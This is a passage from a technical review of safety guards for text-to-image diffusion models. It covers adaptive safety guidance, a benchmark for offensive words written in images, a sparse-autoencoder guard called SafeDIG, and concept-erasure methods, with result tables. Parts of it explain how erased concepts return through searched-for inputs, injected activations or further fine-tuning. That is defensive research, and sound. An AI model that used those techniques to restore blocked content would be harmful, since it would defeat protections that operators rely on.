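|---|---|---|
| None (no guard) | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

The right keywords nearly eliminated the harm, but keywords for hate made results on sexual prompts slightly worse than having no guard. Harm also rose with SAFREE and with a shorter keyword list. With a longer list the increase almost disappeared, and on Stable Diffusion 3 the harm rate fell slightly, from 51.0 to 50.2 per cent. Steering away from the wrong harm can therefore make results worse, but in most of these tests it had little effect on sexual prompts.

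By contrast, every set of keywords helped with violent prompts, and those for sexual content halved the unsafe rate. Some protection carries over between categories, though not equally in both directions. The detectors may explain part of the difference, since NudeNet detects only exposed body parts while Q16 flags many kinds of content.

Combining the categories weakened the guard more consistently. With all seven sets of keywords, 48.8 per cent of the images from sexual prompts were unsafe, compared with 3.2 per cent with the sexual keywords alone. With SAFREE the figures were 63.0 and 32.6 per cent, and on Stable Diffusion 3 they were 18.2 and 7.8 per cent. Adding categories as a precaution against new harms can therefore reduce a guard's protection against the harms it already covered.

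*When Safety Collides* attributes this to the safety directions for different harms diverging and partly cancelling out. If seven directions of equal length are at right angles, their average has only a seventh of the original length along each one, or 38 per cent if the guard scales the average back to full length. If some directions are opposed, even less remains. This is only an illustration, because Safe Latent Diffusion encodes all the keywords as one text instead of averaging directions. But measurements on sexual prompts showed that the combined direction had a weak component along the sexual one, and that the components changed from step to step.

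The proposed remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), steers the image away from only one harm category at each denoising step. It calculates the direction in which each category's keywords would push the image, then picks the category whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to the prompt's. For SAFREE, it instead picks the category whose subspace contains the largest part of the prompt's embedding.

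With Safe Latent Diffusion, CASG lowered the unsafe rate from 25.2 to 9.8 per cent on T2VSafetyBench and from 12.7 to 10.2 per cent on I2P. Most of the benefit on I2P came from a few categories. Relative to the ordinary guard, the rate fell by 61 per cent for sexual content but by only 1 per cent for harassment. The reductions with SAFREE were smaller, such as from 41.5 to 37.5 per cent on T2VSafetyBench.

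Having GPT-4o choose the category once, before generation, was less reliable. Its rate on T2VSafetyBench was 12.3 per cent, nearly as good as CASG's, but its rate on the Unsafe Diffusion prompts was 20.1 per cent, worse than the ordinary guard's 15.7 per cent. However, CASG's repeated choice is slow because it requires a separate noise prediction for each category at every step. With seven categories, an image took about 10 seconds instead of 4.

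CASG can only choose from the categories on its list. For an unlisted harm, it would steer away from whichever listed category seemed closest, and the table above indicates how much the outcome could vary. It can also weaken protection against familiar harms. When Park and colleagues tried it on a set of adversarial prompts for nudity, adding CASG to Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the unsafe rate from 64.6 to 48.1 per cent, but adding it to SAFREE raised the rate from 27.8 to 72.2 per cent. They were comparing CASG with their own method, so an independent test would be useful.

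### Offensive words in the picture

Newer generators can draw legible text, which gives users another way to produce harmful images. For example, a picture of a panda holding a sign becomes harmful if the sign carries a racial slur. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark for this problem. It combines 437 offensive words, 337 for training and 100 for testing, with 218 prompt templates, and pairs each word with a harmless replacement.

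Detectors built to recognise harmful scenes mostly missed harmful words written in images. Across four generators, MultiHeaded flagged between 6 and 16 per cent of the images, and Stable Diffusion's own safety checker flagged between 27 and 46 per cent. Software that reads the text in an image and passes it to a toxicity classifier flagged between 50 and 91 per cent, but it often failed when the generator had misspelt a word that people could still recognise.

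Kumar and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to select the offensive words in the prompts, so the fact that the same classifier flagged all of them is little evidence that filtering prompts would be enough. They point out that other words become offensive only in combination with the picture, and that a filter outside the model offers no protection once people run the model themselves.

They therefore tried guards that change the model, and measured the results by edit distance. This is the number of letters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn the closest piece of text in the image into the requested word. A good guard increases the distance for offensive words and leaves it unchanged for harmless ones. AURA, a method developed for language models that damps the neurons associated with toxic text, increased it by 2.56 for offensive words and 2.20 for harmless ones, which means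 it mostly made the generator worse at spelling any word.

Kumar and colleagues then made pairs of images that were identical except for the word. They fine-tuned the generator to draw the harmless version in response to the offensive prompt, changing only the few attention layers that control text in the picture. The average edit distances on ToxicBench were:

| Generator | Offensive words, before | Offensive words, after | Harmless words, before | Harmless words, after |
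|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.84 | 5.47 | 2.27 | 4.34 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1.85 | 6.57 | 1.67 | 5.45 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2.11 | 7.80 | 2.35 | 7.10 |

The fine-tuning affected words absent from its training data, but it also damaged harmless text. On Stable Diffusion XL, the distance rose by 5.69 for offensive words and 4.75 for harmless ones. In a user study, participants recognised 78.7 per cent of offensive words before the fine-tuning and 26.6 per cent afterwards. For misspelt offensive words, which the training had not included, the figure fell from 76.4 to 11.5 per cent. For harmless words it fell by about a third, from 83.4 to 55.4 per cent.

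The guard therefore protects against unseen words partly by making text less legible in general, much as a wide edit damages safety-adjacent prompts. The 100 test words are also new examples of a category the guard was trained on, so the test is closer to Latent Guard's test on synonyms than to a test on a new kind of harm. A model whose guard has learned to suppress slurs on signs might still draw a hateful caricature with no words in it.

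## Carrying a safety intervention to a new category in diffusion transformers

When a new kind of harm appears, an operator can build another guard or try to adapt the existing one with a few examples. Xue and colleagues designed SafeDIG (Safe DiT Intervention and Generalization), released in May 2026, to be adapted in this way. It uses a sparse autoencoder to determine how to change the activations of the generator, a diffusion transformer (DiT).

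### Sparse autoencoders

An activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A concept such as blood is usually spread over many of them, and each number contributes to many concepts, so nobody can remove blood by setting one number to zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from $z$:

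$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction called a feature, and the matching entry of $z$ gives its strength. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\big],$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Nobody tells the SAE what the features should mean. Researchers find that out afterwards, by checking which images activate them.

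In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their SAEs turned activations of 1,280 numbers into 20,480 features, of which about 32 were active at once. To remove a concept, they picked the features that were strong in images with the concept and weak in others, multiplied them by a negative number and decoded the result.

They also tested the method on artistic styles that were not in the SAE's training data. They trained the SAE on 25 of 50 styles and measured how often a classifier no longer recognised a style after its removal. This happened in 99.76 per cent of cases for the training styles and 51.00 per cent for the others. The SAE was therefore of some use for new styles, but much less, even though the method still uses example prompts of each new style to select the features.

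Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are better at detecting a concept than at removing it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, tested how well four SAE methods remove objects such as horses. A vision-language model found visible artefacts in 43 to 61 per cent of the edited images, compared with 1 to 2 per cent of unedited ones. The edits pushed many activations outside the denoiser's normal range. In a nudity test, the method SAEmnesia reduced the number of exposed body parts in 4,703 images from 743 to 47, but 98 per cent of its images had artefacts. A ruined image contains no nudity, so the count alone overstates how well the guard works.

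Cassano and colleagues reduced the artefact rate to 39.7 per cent by using the SAE only to locate the nudity and then replacing those parts of the activation with other parts from the same image. This method left 27 exposed body parts.

### How SafeDIG learns and adapts

SafeDIG starts from pairs of prompts. If the harmful prompt asks for a boxer beating a referee bloody, the safe version might show the two shaking hands in the same ring, with the same lighting and style. Xue and colleagues discarded a pair if the rewrite was still unsafe, introduced a different harm or changed the rest of the scene. They ran both prompts through the generator and subtracted the harmful prompt's activation from the safe one's:

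$$a=a^{+}-a^{-}.$$

The subtraction cancels much of what the two prompts share, such as the ring and the lighting, and the SAE learns to reconstruct the differences that remain. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that such a difference is only an empirical signal of safety, since no rewrite changes only the harm.

The activations can come from the text encoder, from the double-stream blocks, where the denoiser still keeps text and image tokens apart, or from the later single-stream blocks, which lie close to the final picture. SafeDIG scores each combination of a position $\ell$ and a steering operation $o$ before training any SAE:

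$$R=w_1H+w_2M+w_3S-w_4C.$$

$H$ is the cosine similarity between the activation differences at that position and the text embedding of the harm category, and $M$ is their similarity to the image tokens. $S$ is high if the operation makes similar changes across prompts and denoising steps. $C$ is a penalty that combines the size of the activation, the running time and the strength of the intervention. The four weights add up to 1, and SafeDIG uses the combination with the highest score.

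To adapt the guard to a new category, Xue and colleagues froze the SAE's encoder $E$ and retrained only its decoder $D$:

$$\min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{new category}}\,\lVert a-D(E(a))\rVert_2^2+\mu\,\Omega.$$

The term $\Omega$ discourages changes that would weaken protection against the old categories. The adaptation used 64 or 256 examples of the new category and went through the data once. Old examples made up a fifth of the training mix.

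Freezing the encoder limits overfitting, but the guard can then learn a new harm only if the old features already respond to it. If the encoder gives a hateful caricature and a friendly cartoon the same code, no decoder can treat them differently. Park and colleagues measured little overlap between categories in a text encoder, which is a reason to doubt that the old features will suffice, although the denoiser may represent harms differently.

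### Blend and Repel

SafeDIG has two ways of changing an activation during generation. Blend moves it part of the way towards the SAE's reconstruction:

$$a'=(1-\beta)\,a+\beta\,\hat a.$$

With $\beta=0.2$, the default strength on FLUX, the activation moves a fifth of the way. Repel first keeps only the features associated with harm and decodes them into $\hat a_{\text{harm}}$. It then moves the activation in the opposite direction:

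$$a'=a-\gamma\,(\hat a_{\text{harm}}-a).$$

Suppose the activation is the sum of a harmful part $h$ and a remainder $r$, and that the SAE recovers $h$ exactly. The new activation is then $h+(1+\gamma)\,r$. The remainder grows while the harmful part stays the same size, so the harmful part makes up a smaller share of the total. If no harmful feature is active, the formula still enlarges the whole activation, apart from the decoder's constant term. Repel can therefore also alter a harmless picture, although SafeDIG caps the size of the change.

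Both operations feed the SAE a complete activation, but it was trained on differences between two activations. The boxer, the ring and the lighting mostly cancel out in those differences, but a complete activation includes them all. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) studied the reverse case in language models, where an SAE trained on complete activations was used to decompose a steering vector, and found that the decomposition can be misleading. Cassano and colleagues explain that steering vectors are distributed differently from the training data and need negative feature strengths, which an SAE can't represent. SafeDIG may have a similar mismatch between the data its SAE was trained on and the activations it receives in use.

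Reconstruction alone can also damage a picture. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), an SAE distorted a picture of a melting clock before any steering, and the researchers switched to a simple linear classifier to find the direction. Cywiński and Deja partly avoid this problem by adding back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which Blend does not do.

### Results on two generators

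Xue and colleagues used six I2P categories as the source and sexual content as the target, and generated ten images for each of the 4,703 prompts. Besides SAFREE and SAeUron, they tested EraseDiff and Erasing, two methods that erase concepts by changing the weights. Each cell below gives the prompt-level unsafe rate and then the image-level rate, in per cent:

| Guard | FLUX.1 Dev, sexual | FLUX.1 Dev, all seven | SD 3.5 Large, sexual | SD 3.5 Large, all seven |
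|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.56 / 16.49 | 53.97 / 24.74 | 68.00 / 29.63 | 77.79 / 45.71 |
| SAFREE | 51.87 / 20.47 | 61.34 / 30.06 | 52.34 / 22.28 | 67.00 / 36.76 |
| SAeUron | 48.56 / 14.93 | 57.31 / 21.02 | 75.78 / 26.06 | 84.11 / 39.64 |
| EraseDiff | 42.44 / 15.86 | 53.81 / 23.66 | 65.89 / 29.76 | 75.30 / 45.05 |
| Erasing | 49.22 / 15.36 | 58.47 / 23.05 | 48.44 / 19.91 | 64.81 / 35.90 |
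| SafeDIG | 30.29 / 7.98 | 38.01 / 11.51 | 44.71 / 16.23 | 55.36 / 25.69 |

SafeDIG had the lowest rates throughout. On FLUX, it removed about half of the unsafe images in the target category and roughly the same share in most of the source categories. Among the source categories, it worked least well on hate, where the prompt-level rate fell only from 57.14 to 51.34 per cent. On Stable Diffusion, 44.71 per cent of sexual prompts still produced at least one unsafe image, about the same as on FLUX with no guard.

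The prompt-level rates fell less than the image-level rates because unsafe images cluster on some prompts, as FLUX's overall rates showed. If each image's safety had been independent of its prompt, about 83 per cent of sexual prompts would have produced at least one unsafe image in ten on the unguarded model. Only 44.56 per cent did, and those prompts averaged 3.7 unsafe images. The vague wording of many I2P prompts probably explains much of the clustering. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) found I2P not explicit enough, so it relies mainly on a different dataset for nudity. With SafeDIG, 30 per cent of the sexual prompts still produced at least one unsafe image in ten, and those prompts averaged 2.6.

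SAeUron and Erasing lowered FLUX's image-level rate but raised its prompt-level rate, so fewer images were unsafe but they came from more prompts. Perhaps these guards alter every image somewhat, so prompts that used to be safe can now produce something the detectors flag. Reporting only one of the rates would have given a misleading impression of both guards.

### SAFREE and the other rival guards

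SAFREE made results worse in every category at both levels on FLUX, but improved them in every category on Stable Diffusion 3.5, including sexual content, for which Xue and colleagues had given it no keywords. *SAFREE* (2024), the paper that introduced the guard, reports 47 per cent fewer unsafe outputs on Stable Diffusion 3, also a diffusion transformer, so the architecture alone does not explain the failure on FLUX.

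The text encoder may have contributed. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) notes that guards which modify embeddings were designed for CLIP, whereas FLUX also uses the T5 encoder. But Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses T5 too, so this can only be part of the explanation. Nobody has tested it directly.

None of the four rival guards was designed for these generators, and Xue and colleagues adapted them all. A weak result may therefore also reflect a poor adaptation more than the method.

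The comparison on sexual content was also unequal, because SafeDIG had examples of sexual content, while EraseDiff and Erasing were trained only on the six source categories and SAFREE's keywords covered only those six. Even so, Erasing's prompt-level rate for sexual content on Stable Diffusion was within four percentage points of SafeDIG's. SafeDIG's lead on the source categories is better evidence for the method, because the other methods had been fitted to those same harms.

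### Early, middle and late positions

Xue and colleagues also placed an SAE at each of three positions on FLUX and measured the unsafe rates before and after adaptation to sexual content. The figures are again prompt-level and image-level rates in per cent:

| Position | Sexual, before | Sexual, after | All seven, before | All seven, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 44.56 / 16.49 | – | 53.97 / 24.74 | – |
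| Text encoder (early) | 50.11 / 13.93 | 44.67 / 12.94 | 56.25 / 19.74 | 56.03 / 20.51 |
| Double-stream block (middle) | 51.22 / 16.17 | 43.44 / 11.79 | 60.69 / 24.25 | 54.28 / 18.93 |
| Single-stream block (late) | 51.00 / 15.88 | 46.78 / 14.69 | 57.58 / 21.76 | 60.11 / 24.40 |

The "before" columns for sexual content are the study's closest equivalent to a test on a held-out category, because the SAE had not yet received any examples from that category. The image-level rate fell by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points, while the prompt-level rate rose by about six points. There was therefore little protection against the new category until the guard was adapted.

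After adaptation, the SAE worked best at the middle position. The model then produced about a quarter fewer unsafe images overall than it did unguarded, but its overall prompt-level rate was no better, at 54.28 per cent against 53.97. Xue and colleagues describe the result more favourably, as a "negative transfer sacrifice", because the overall prompt-level rate was 6.41 points lower than with the unadapted SAE. At the middle position, the unadapted SAE had made the model less safe at prompt level than it was with no guard.

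When Xue and colleagues repeated the experiment with violence as the target and sexual content among the source categories, the late position failed badly. After adaptation, its prompt-level rate on violence was 70.59 per cent, compared with 51.96 per cent without a guard, and its overall rate rose to 66.79 per cent. They suggest that the late blocks are too closely tied to image details. The middle position again did best overall, with rates of 51.54 and 17.90 per cent on violence.

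For violence, however, the middle position provided most of its benefit before adaptation. The image-level rate fell from 23.65 to 18.36 per cent without any examples of violence, and adding examples lowered it only to 17.90 per cent. The old features may already have covered violence, because the source categories included shocking content and self-harm, which can look much like it.

The results can also be unstable, since replacing one of the six source categories changed the result for another by about seven percentage points. Self-harm was a source category in both experiments, but its image-level rate at the middle position before adaptation was 26.35 per cent in the first and 19.06 per cent in the second. All the training runs used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much a new seed would change the rates. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that the change could be considerable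 for categories unlike the training data.

### The gap between one position and the full system

The full system did far better than any single position, with an overall prompt-level rate of 38.01 per cent compared with 54.28 per cent for the middle position. Xue and colleagues describe the middle position with adaptation as SafeDIG without its routing step, which would make routing responsible for the 16-point difference. But routing, as defined, only uses scores to choose a position and an operation, and the middle position was already the best of the three.

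In a second variant, Xue and colleagues removed the adapted SAE and kept only the routing. The overall rates were 46.46 per cent at prompt level and 16.86 per cent at image level, both lower than for any adapted SAE in the table above. This result is even harder to explain, because routing only chooses where to intervene and cannot make a picture safer unless something then intervenes there.

Xue and colleagues do not name the combination of block, operation and strength behind the main results, so the full system may have used a different one. It may also have filtered prompts. An appendix defines a score for a prompt's highest similarity to a set of safety concepts and mentions a rule to "allow", "detox" or "drop" prompts, but does not explain how the experiments used it. If the full system rewrote or rejected risky prompts, some of its advantage would come from ordinary prompt filtering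 rather than from transferring SAE features. Testing the same system with the rule switched off would show how much.

### A few examples are not zero

SafeDIG's main result measures few-shot adaptation, in which a guard learns a new category from a few examples. Such adaptation is useful to an operator who has found a new harm and can collect 64 prompts for it, but the result doesn't show that the guard would stop a harm nobody has noticed.

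The adaptation examples may also have been part of the test, because Xue and colleagues tested on all 4,703 I2P prompts and describe no separate test set. This overlap seems to matter little for the target category. When they adapted the middle position with sexual prompts from MMA, a collection of adversarial prompts, and tested it on I2P, the rates on sexual content were 43.89 and 12.02 per cent, almost the same as with I2P examples. However, the source SAE had still learned from the other six I2P categories before it was tested on them. On the MMA prompts themselves, the MMA-adapted guard lowered the image-level rate from 15.49 to 13.32 per cent but raised the prompt-level rate from 46.34 to 52.05 per cent.

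Image size is another possible problem. Xue and colleagues generated the FLUX images at 256 by 256 pixels, whereas *SHIFT* (2026), another study of activation steering on FLUX, used 512 by 512. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, they describe using 512 by 512 for ordinary generation and 256 by 256 for steering. If the guarded images really were smaller than the unguarded ones, the size difference may have affected the detectors' results, and part of the measured improvement on that model would not reflect safer content.

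The effect on harmless images is also uncertain. At the three positions on FLUX, the CLIP score stayed between 26.2 and 27.8. After adaptation, FID was 1.44 for the text encoder, 6.36 for the middle position and 11.89 for the late one. A higher FID means a larger change to the images as a group, so the position that transferred best also changed them more than the text encoder did. Xue and colleagues report neither score for the full system, and they did not test safety-adjacent prompts, such as the boxer resting between rounds.

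## What concept erasure changes and what it leaves in the weights

Concept erasure changes the model's weights once, whereas SafeDIG corrects the denoiser's activations each time the model generates an image. Every copy of the edited weights therefore includes the protection, including copies that people download. How well the protection holds up under new wording or further training depends partly on whether the edit removed the model's ability to generate the concept or only blocked the route from the prompt to the image.

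### ESD: training the denoiser to steer away

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs the concept's name but no example images. It uses a frozen copy of the original denoiser and a second copy that it trains. The second copy produces partly denoised images from the concept's prompt. The frozen copy predicts the noise in each image twice, once with the concept $c$ and once without a prompt, and the second copy learns to match a combination of the two:

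$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon^*(z_t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon^*(z_t,c)-\epsilon^*(z_t)\big].$$

Here $\epsilon^*$ is the frozen copy's prediction and $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure. If $\eta$ were zero, the denoiser would learn to predict noise as if the concept were not in the prompt. At the usual value of 1, the target is as far from that concept-free prediction as the frozen copy's prediction with the concept is, but in the opposite direction.

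Suppose that, for one element of the latent, the frozen copy predicts 0.5 with the prompt and 0.2 without it. The target is then −0.1. Classifier-free guidance magnifies the difference when the model generates an image. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 2.45, and the edited model's is −2.05 if its prediction without a prompt is still 0.2. ESD sets no target for the prediction without a prompt, so it doesn't directly train the denoiser to assign a low probability to pictures of the concept.

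The method has two main versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, and ESD-u trains only the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x mostly affected prompts with his name, while ESD-u also removed parts of his style from images imitating other artists. They recommended ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention nudity. Later experiments contradict their claim that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights.

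### UCE: replacing the concept by calculation

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a single calculation. In each cross-attention layer, one matrix turns a word's embedding into a key, which determines where in the picture the word has influence, and another turns it into a value, which determines what the word contributes there. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) looks for new matrices that do two things. An erased concept $c$ should produce the output that a replacement $c^*$ used to produce, and every concept $p$ on a preservation list should produce the same output as before. UCE minimises the squared errors on both:

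$$\min_W\;\sum_{c\in E}\lVert Wc-W^{\text{old}}c^*\rVert^2+\sum_{p\in P}\lVert Wp-W^{\text{old}}p\rVert^2 .$$

An artist's name could be replaced with "art", and "nudity" is replaced with an empty prompt. A formula computes the edit in under a minute. Erasing 100 artists lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions only from 31.3 to 30.1, but erasing 500 lowered it to 21.1.

The formula also indicates what happens to a synonym. Using the solution as *SPEED* (2025) writes it, for one erased concept $c$ and any other embedding $x$,

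$$Wx=W^{\text{old}}x+\rho(x)\,W^{\text{old}}(c^*-c).$$

$\rho(x)$ is close to 1 for the concept itself, close to 0 for preserved concepts, and in between for most related words. A synonym with $\rho=0.3$ receives three tenths of the correction and may keep much of its old meaning. UCE changes only these matrices, so the layers that generate shapes and textures keep their original weights.

### What later methods changed

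Some developers changed what the erased concept is mapped to. *All but One* (2023) notes that ESD tends to turn the concept into something unrelated and to disturb other pictures. SDD therefore maps the concept to the empty prompt, without pushing beyond it. *SDErasure* (Miao, Fang and colleagues) attributes similar side effects to using one strategy for every concept.

RECE and AdvUn try to cover more inputs. RECE repeats a UCE-style edit. After each round, it derives an embedding that still produces the concept and erases that too. It does this three times in the settings given in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). AdvUn adds adversarial training to ESD. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), AdvUn's developers found that erasing in the text encoder gave the best resistance to adversarial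 prompts.

Erasure methods have also expanded to more concepts and other architectures. MACE can erase up to 100 concepts at once by training a small adapter for each one and merging the adapters with a formula, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an adaptation of ESD for flow-matching models that applies the same negative guidance to the predicted velocity and also suppresses attention to the concept's words.

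### Avoidance or removal

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a NeurIPS paper, proposed two accounts of what such edits do. Bayes' rule makes the difference clear:

$$p(\text{image}\mid\text{prompt})\;\propto\;p(\text{image})\;p(\text{prompt}\mid\text{image}).$$

Guidance-based avoidance disrupts how the model gets from a prompt to matching pictures. If the erased concept is churches, the model could still draw one, but asking for a church no longer steers it towards one. Destruction-based removal makes the model unlikely to draw a church whatever the prompt.

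If erasure works by avoidance, the concept can return under prompt shift when new wording reaches it by a route that the edit did not block. If it works by removal, no wording should bring the concept back, but similar concepts may suffer too. The two accounts also differ on model-state shift, although Lu and colleagues did not alter the weights after erasure in their tests. A later change to the weights could restore an avoided concept just by undoing the redirection, whereas the model would have to learn a removed concept again, presumably from pictures that contain it.

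To tell the two apart, Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and gave the edited models several kinds of help. They searched for inputs that would revive the concept. They had the original model carry out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finish the picture. They also added extra noise during generation, so that the model would explore more possible images. A classifier then looked for the concept. The figures below, from the preprint, are the percentages of images in which it recognised the erased concept or, in the last column, unrelated concepts that should have survived:

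| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched-for input | Started picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

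All seven methods appear to work with ordinary prompts. The other tests suggest that UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u teach the model to avoid the concept more than they remove it. RECE resisted one type of adversarial prompt fairly well (7.2 per cent), but it also seems closer to avoidance because it often completed partly made pictures of the concept. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely, comes closest to removal.

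Two methods are harder to classify. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. It did well on all the tests in the table, but the edited model could still fill in the missing part of a recognisable *Starry Night*. STEREO searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains the model against them. It was less effective when the model was given a partly finished picture than when it was given inputs found by search.

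In the filling-in test, the unedited model scored 77.7 per cent and the edited models scored between 61.7 and 69.1 per cent. These scores are less useful because the classifier saw the whole image, including the parts kept from the original picture.

Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated in place of the concept as erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images moved steadily towards one consistent substitute. This is what we would expect if erasure removes the concept and the model then generates the nearest thing it still can. ESD produced more varied substitutes.

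General damage to the generator could also explain why it fails these tests, and the three methods with the fewest recoveries did the most damage to unrelated concepts. But damage can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient-ascent model still drew about half of the unrelated concepts recognisably and almost none of the erased ones. In the final version of the study, which adds a test that uses a classifier to steer the latent, Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. None of the 13 concepts was a category of harm, and the preprint leaves abstract ideas such as violence for later work.

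### An audit of the model's internal features

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look inside the edited models. They audited six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, SPEED, MACE and SDErasure) across 13 concepts: four objects, four artistic styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity.

Shi and colleagues first compared prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene. They used an autoencoder trained on the original model's activations to find features that responded less to the concept after erasure. They then added a fixed combination of about 30 such features to the edited model's activations, at strengths taken from the original model, without changing the prompts or the weights. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage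 points more often than when random features were added, and if a statistical test confirmed the difference.

Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough suitable images to audit. The concept came back in 40 of them:

| Concepts | Combinations audited | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

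The audit recovered 9 of 13 concepts after UCE, 8 of 13 after ESD-x and 5 of 13 after ESD-u. The figure for ESD-u may be lower because it erases concepts more thoroughly, or because the audit intervened in places better suited to the other five methods, which change only cross-attention.

These totals probably overestimate how often the method would succeed in new tests. Shi and colleagues ran each audit with two rules for choosing where to intervene and counted a success under either one. With a single rule, the totals were 22 and 37. They had also seen test results before making some of their choices, and they call this part of the study exploratory. For cats erased with UCE, the exploratory success rate was 76 per cent. In a fresh test with the procedure fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none with random features, a difference smaller than the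 20-point margin they had set. In a sample for human raters, 10 of 20 images showed a recognisable cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 with random features. In a small trial on FLUX.1-schnell with another erasure method, the concept was found in 11 of 48 images, compared with 8 of 48 with random features.

The audit does not measure how much of a concept remains, and Shi and colleagues say this is unresolved. The added features come from the original model and can make a cat appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for one, so some of the information in the picture comes from the audit itself. But the addition is the same at every position in the image and contains no drawing of a cat, so the later layers presumably still turn it into one. This would be unsurprising for UCE, which leaves those layers unchanged. A failed recovery is weak evidence of removal, since another direction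 might have worked. For example, a simple average difference between activations restored the brushwork of Van Gogh and Monet when the selected features did not.

### When further training brings a concept back

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) trained models a little further after erasure with ESD or UCE, to try to restore the erased concept. The erased objects often came back. A classifier recognised them in 75 per cent of the original model's images and in 0.5 per cent after ESD. Further training raised this to 47 or 77 per cent, depending on the procedure. After UCE, further training raised the figure from 11 per cent to 49 or 58 per cent.

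Liu and Zhang take this as evidence that erasure leaves the concept dormant in the weights. That fits the results on avoidance, but learning the concept anew can produce the same outcome, and one of their two procedures used pictures of the concept. Some scores also ended far above the original model's. For Caravaggio's style, the similarity score was 0.23 in the original model, 0.10 after erasure with ESD and 0.97 after the further training. Reviving a dormant concept can't alone explain an increase of that size. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same training to a model that had never learned the concept and comparing how quickly each model produces it.

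### From a trace to ordinary use

These experiments show that someone who has the weights can restore an erased concept, so a company that releases an edited model can't rely on erasure to stop a determined user. They are much weaker evidence about a service whose users can only type prompts, because each of the stronger probes adds something such users don't have, such as activations from the original model or training aimed at the concept. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) found starting latents from which edited models produce good images of erased concepts, but an ordinary generator starts from random noise and may almost never draw such a latent.

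Some evidence concerns ordinary conditions. Before applying any probe, Shi and colleagues had to exclude about a fifth of their candidate combinations of prompt and random seed because the edited model had not suppressed the concept well enough. Lu and colleagues found that ESD and UCE models almost never drew the erased concept with the usual deterministic sampler, but the classifier recognised it in 13 to 20 per cent of images with a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. For their extra-noise test, they made several attempts and kept the image closest to the concept. If they did the same in this comparison, the rate for a single image would be lower. Even so, an operator who changes the sampler should test the erasure again.

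Benign fine-tuning changes a model's weights without aiming to bring the erased concept back, so it falls between ordinary prompting and deliberate restoration. If erasure only teaches a model to avoid a concept, the concept can return, but it won't necessarily be likely to. Even if every probe finds the concept in a model, the model could still suppress it after fine-tuning on landscapes. Testing for a return means giving the model the same ordinary prompts before and after harmless training, as Alam and colleagues did.

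## Fine-tuning a model after its safety training

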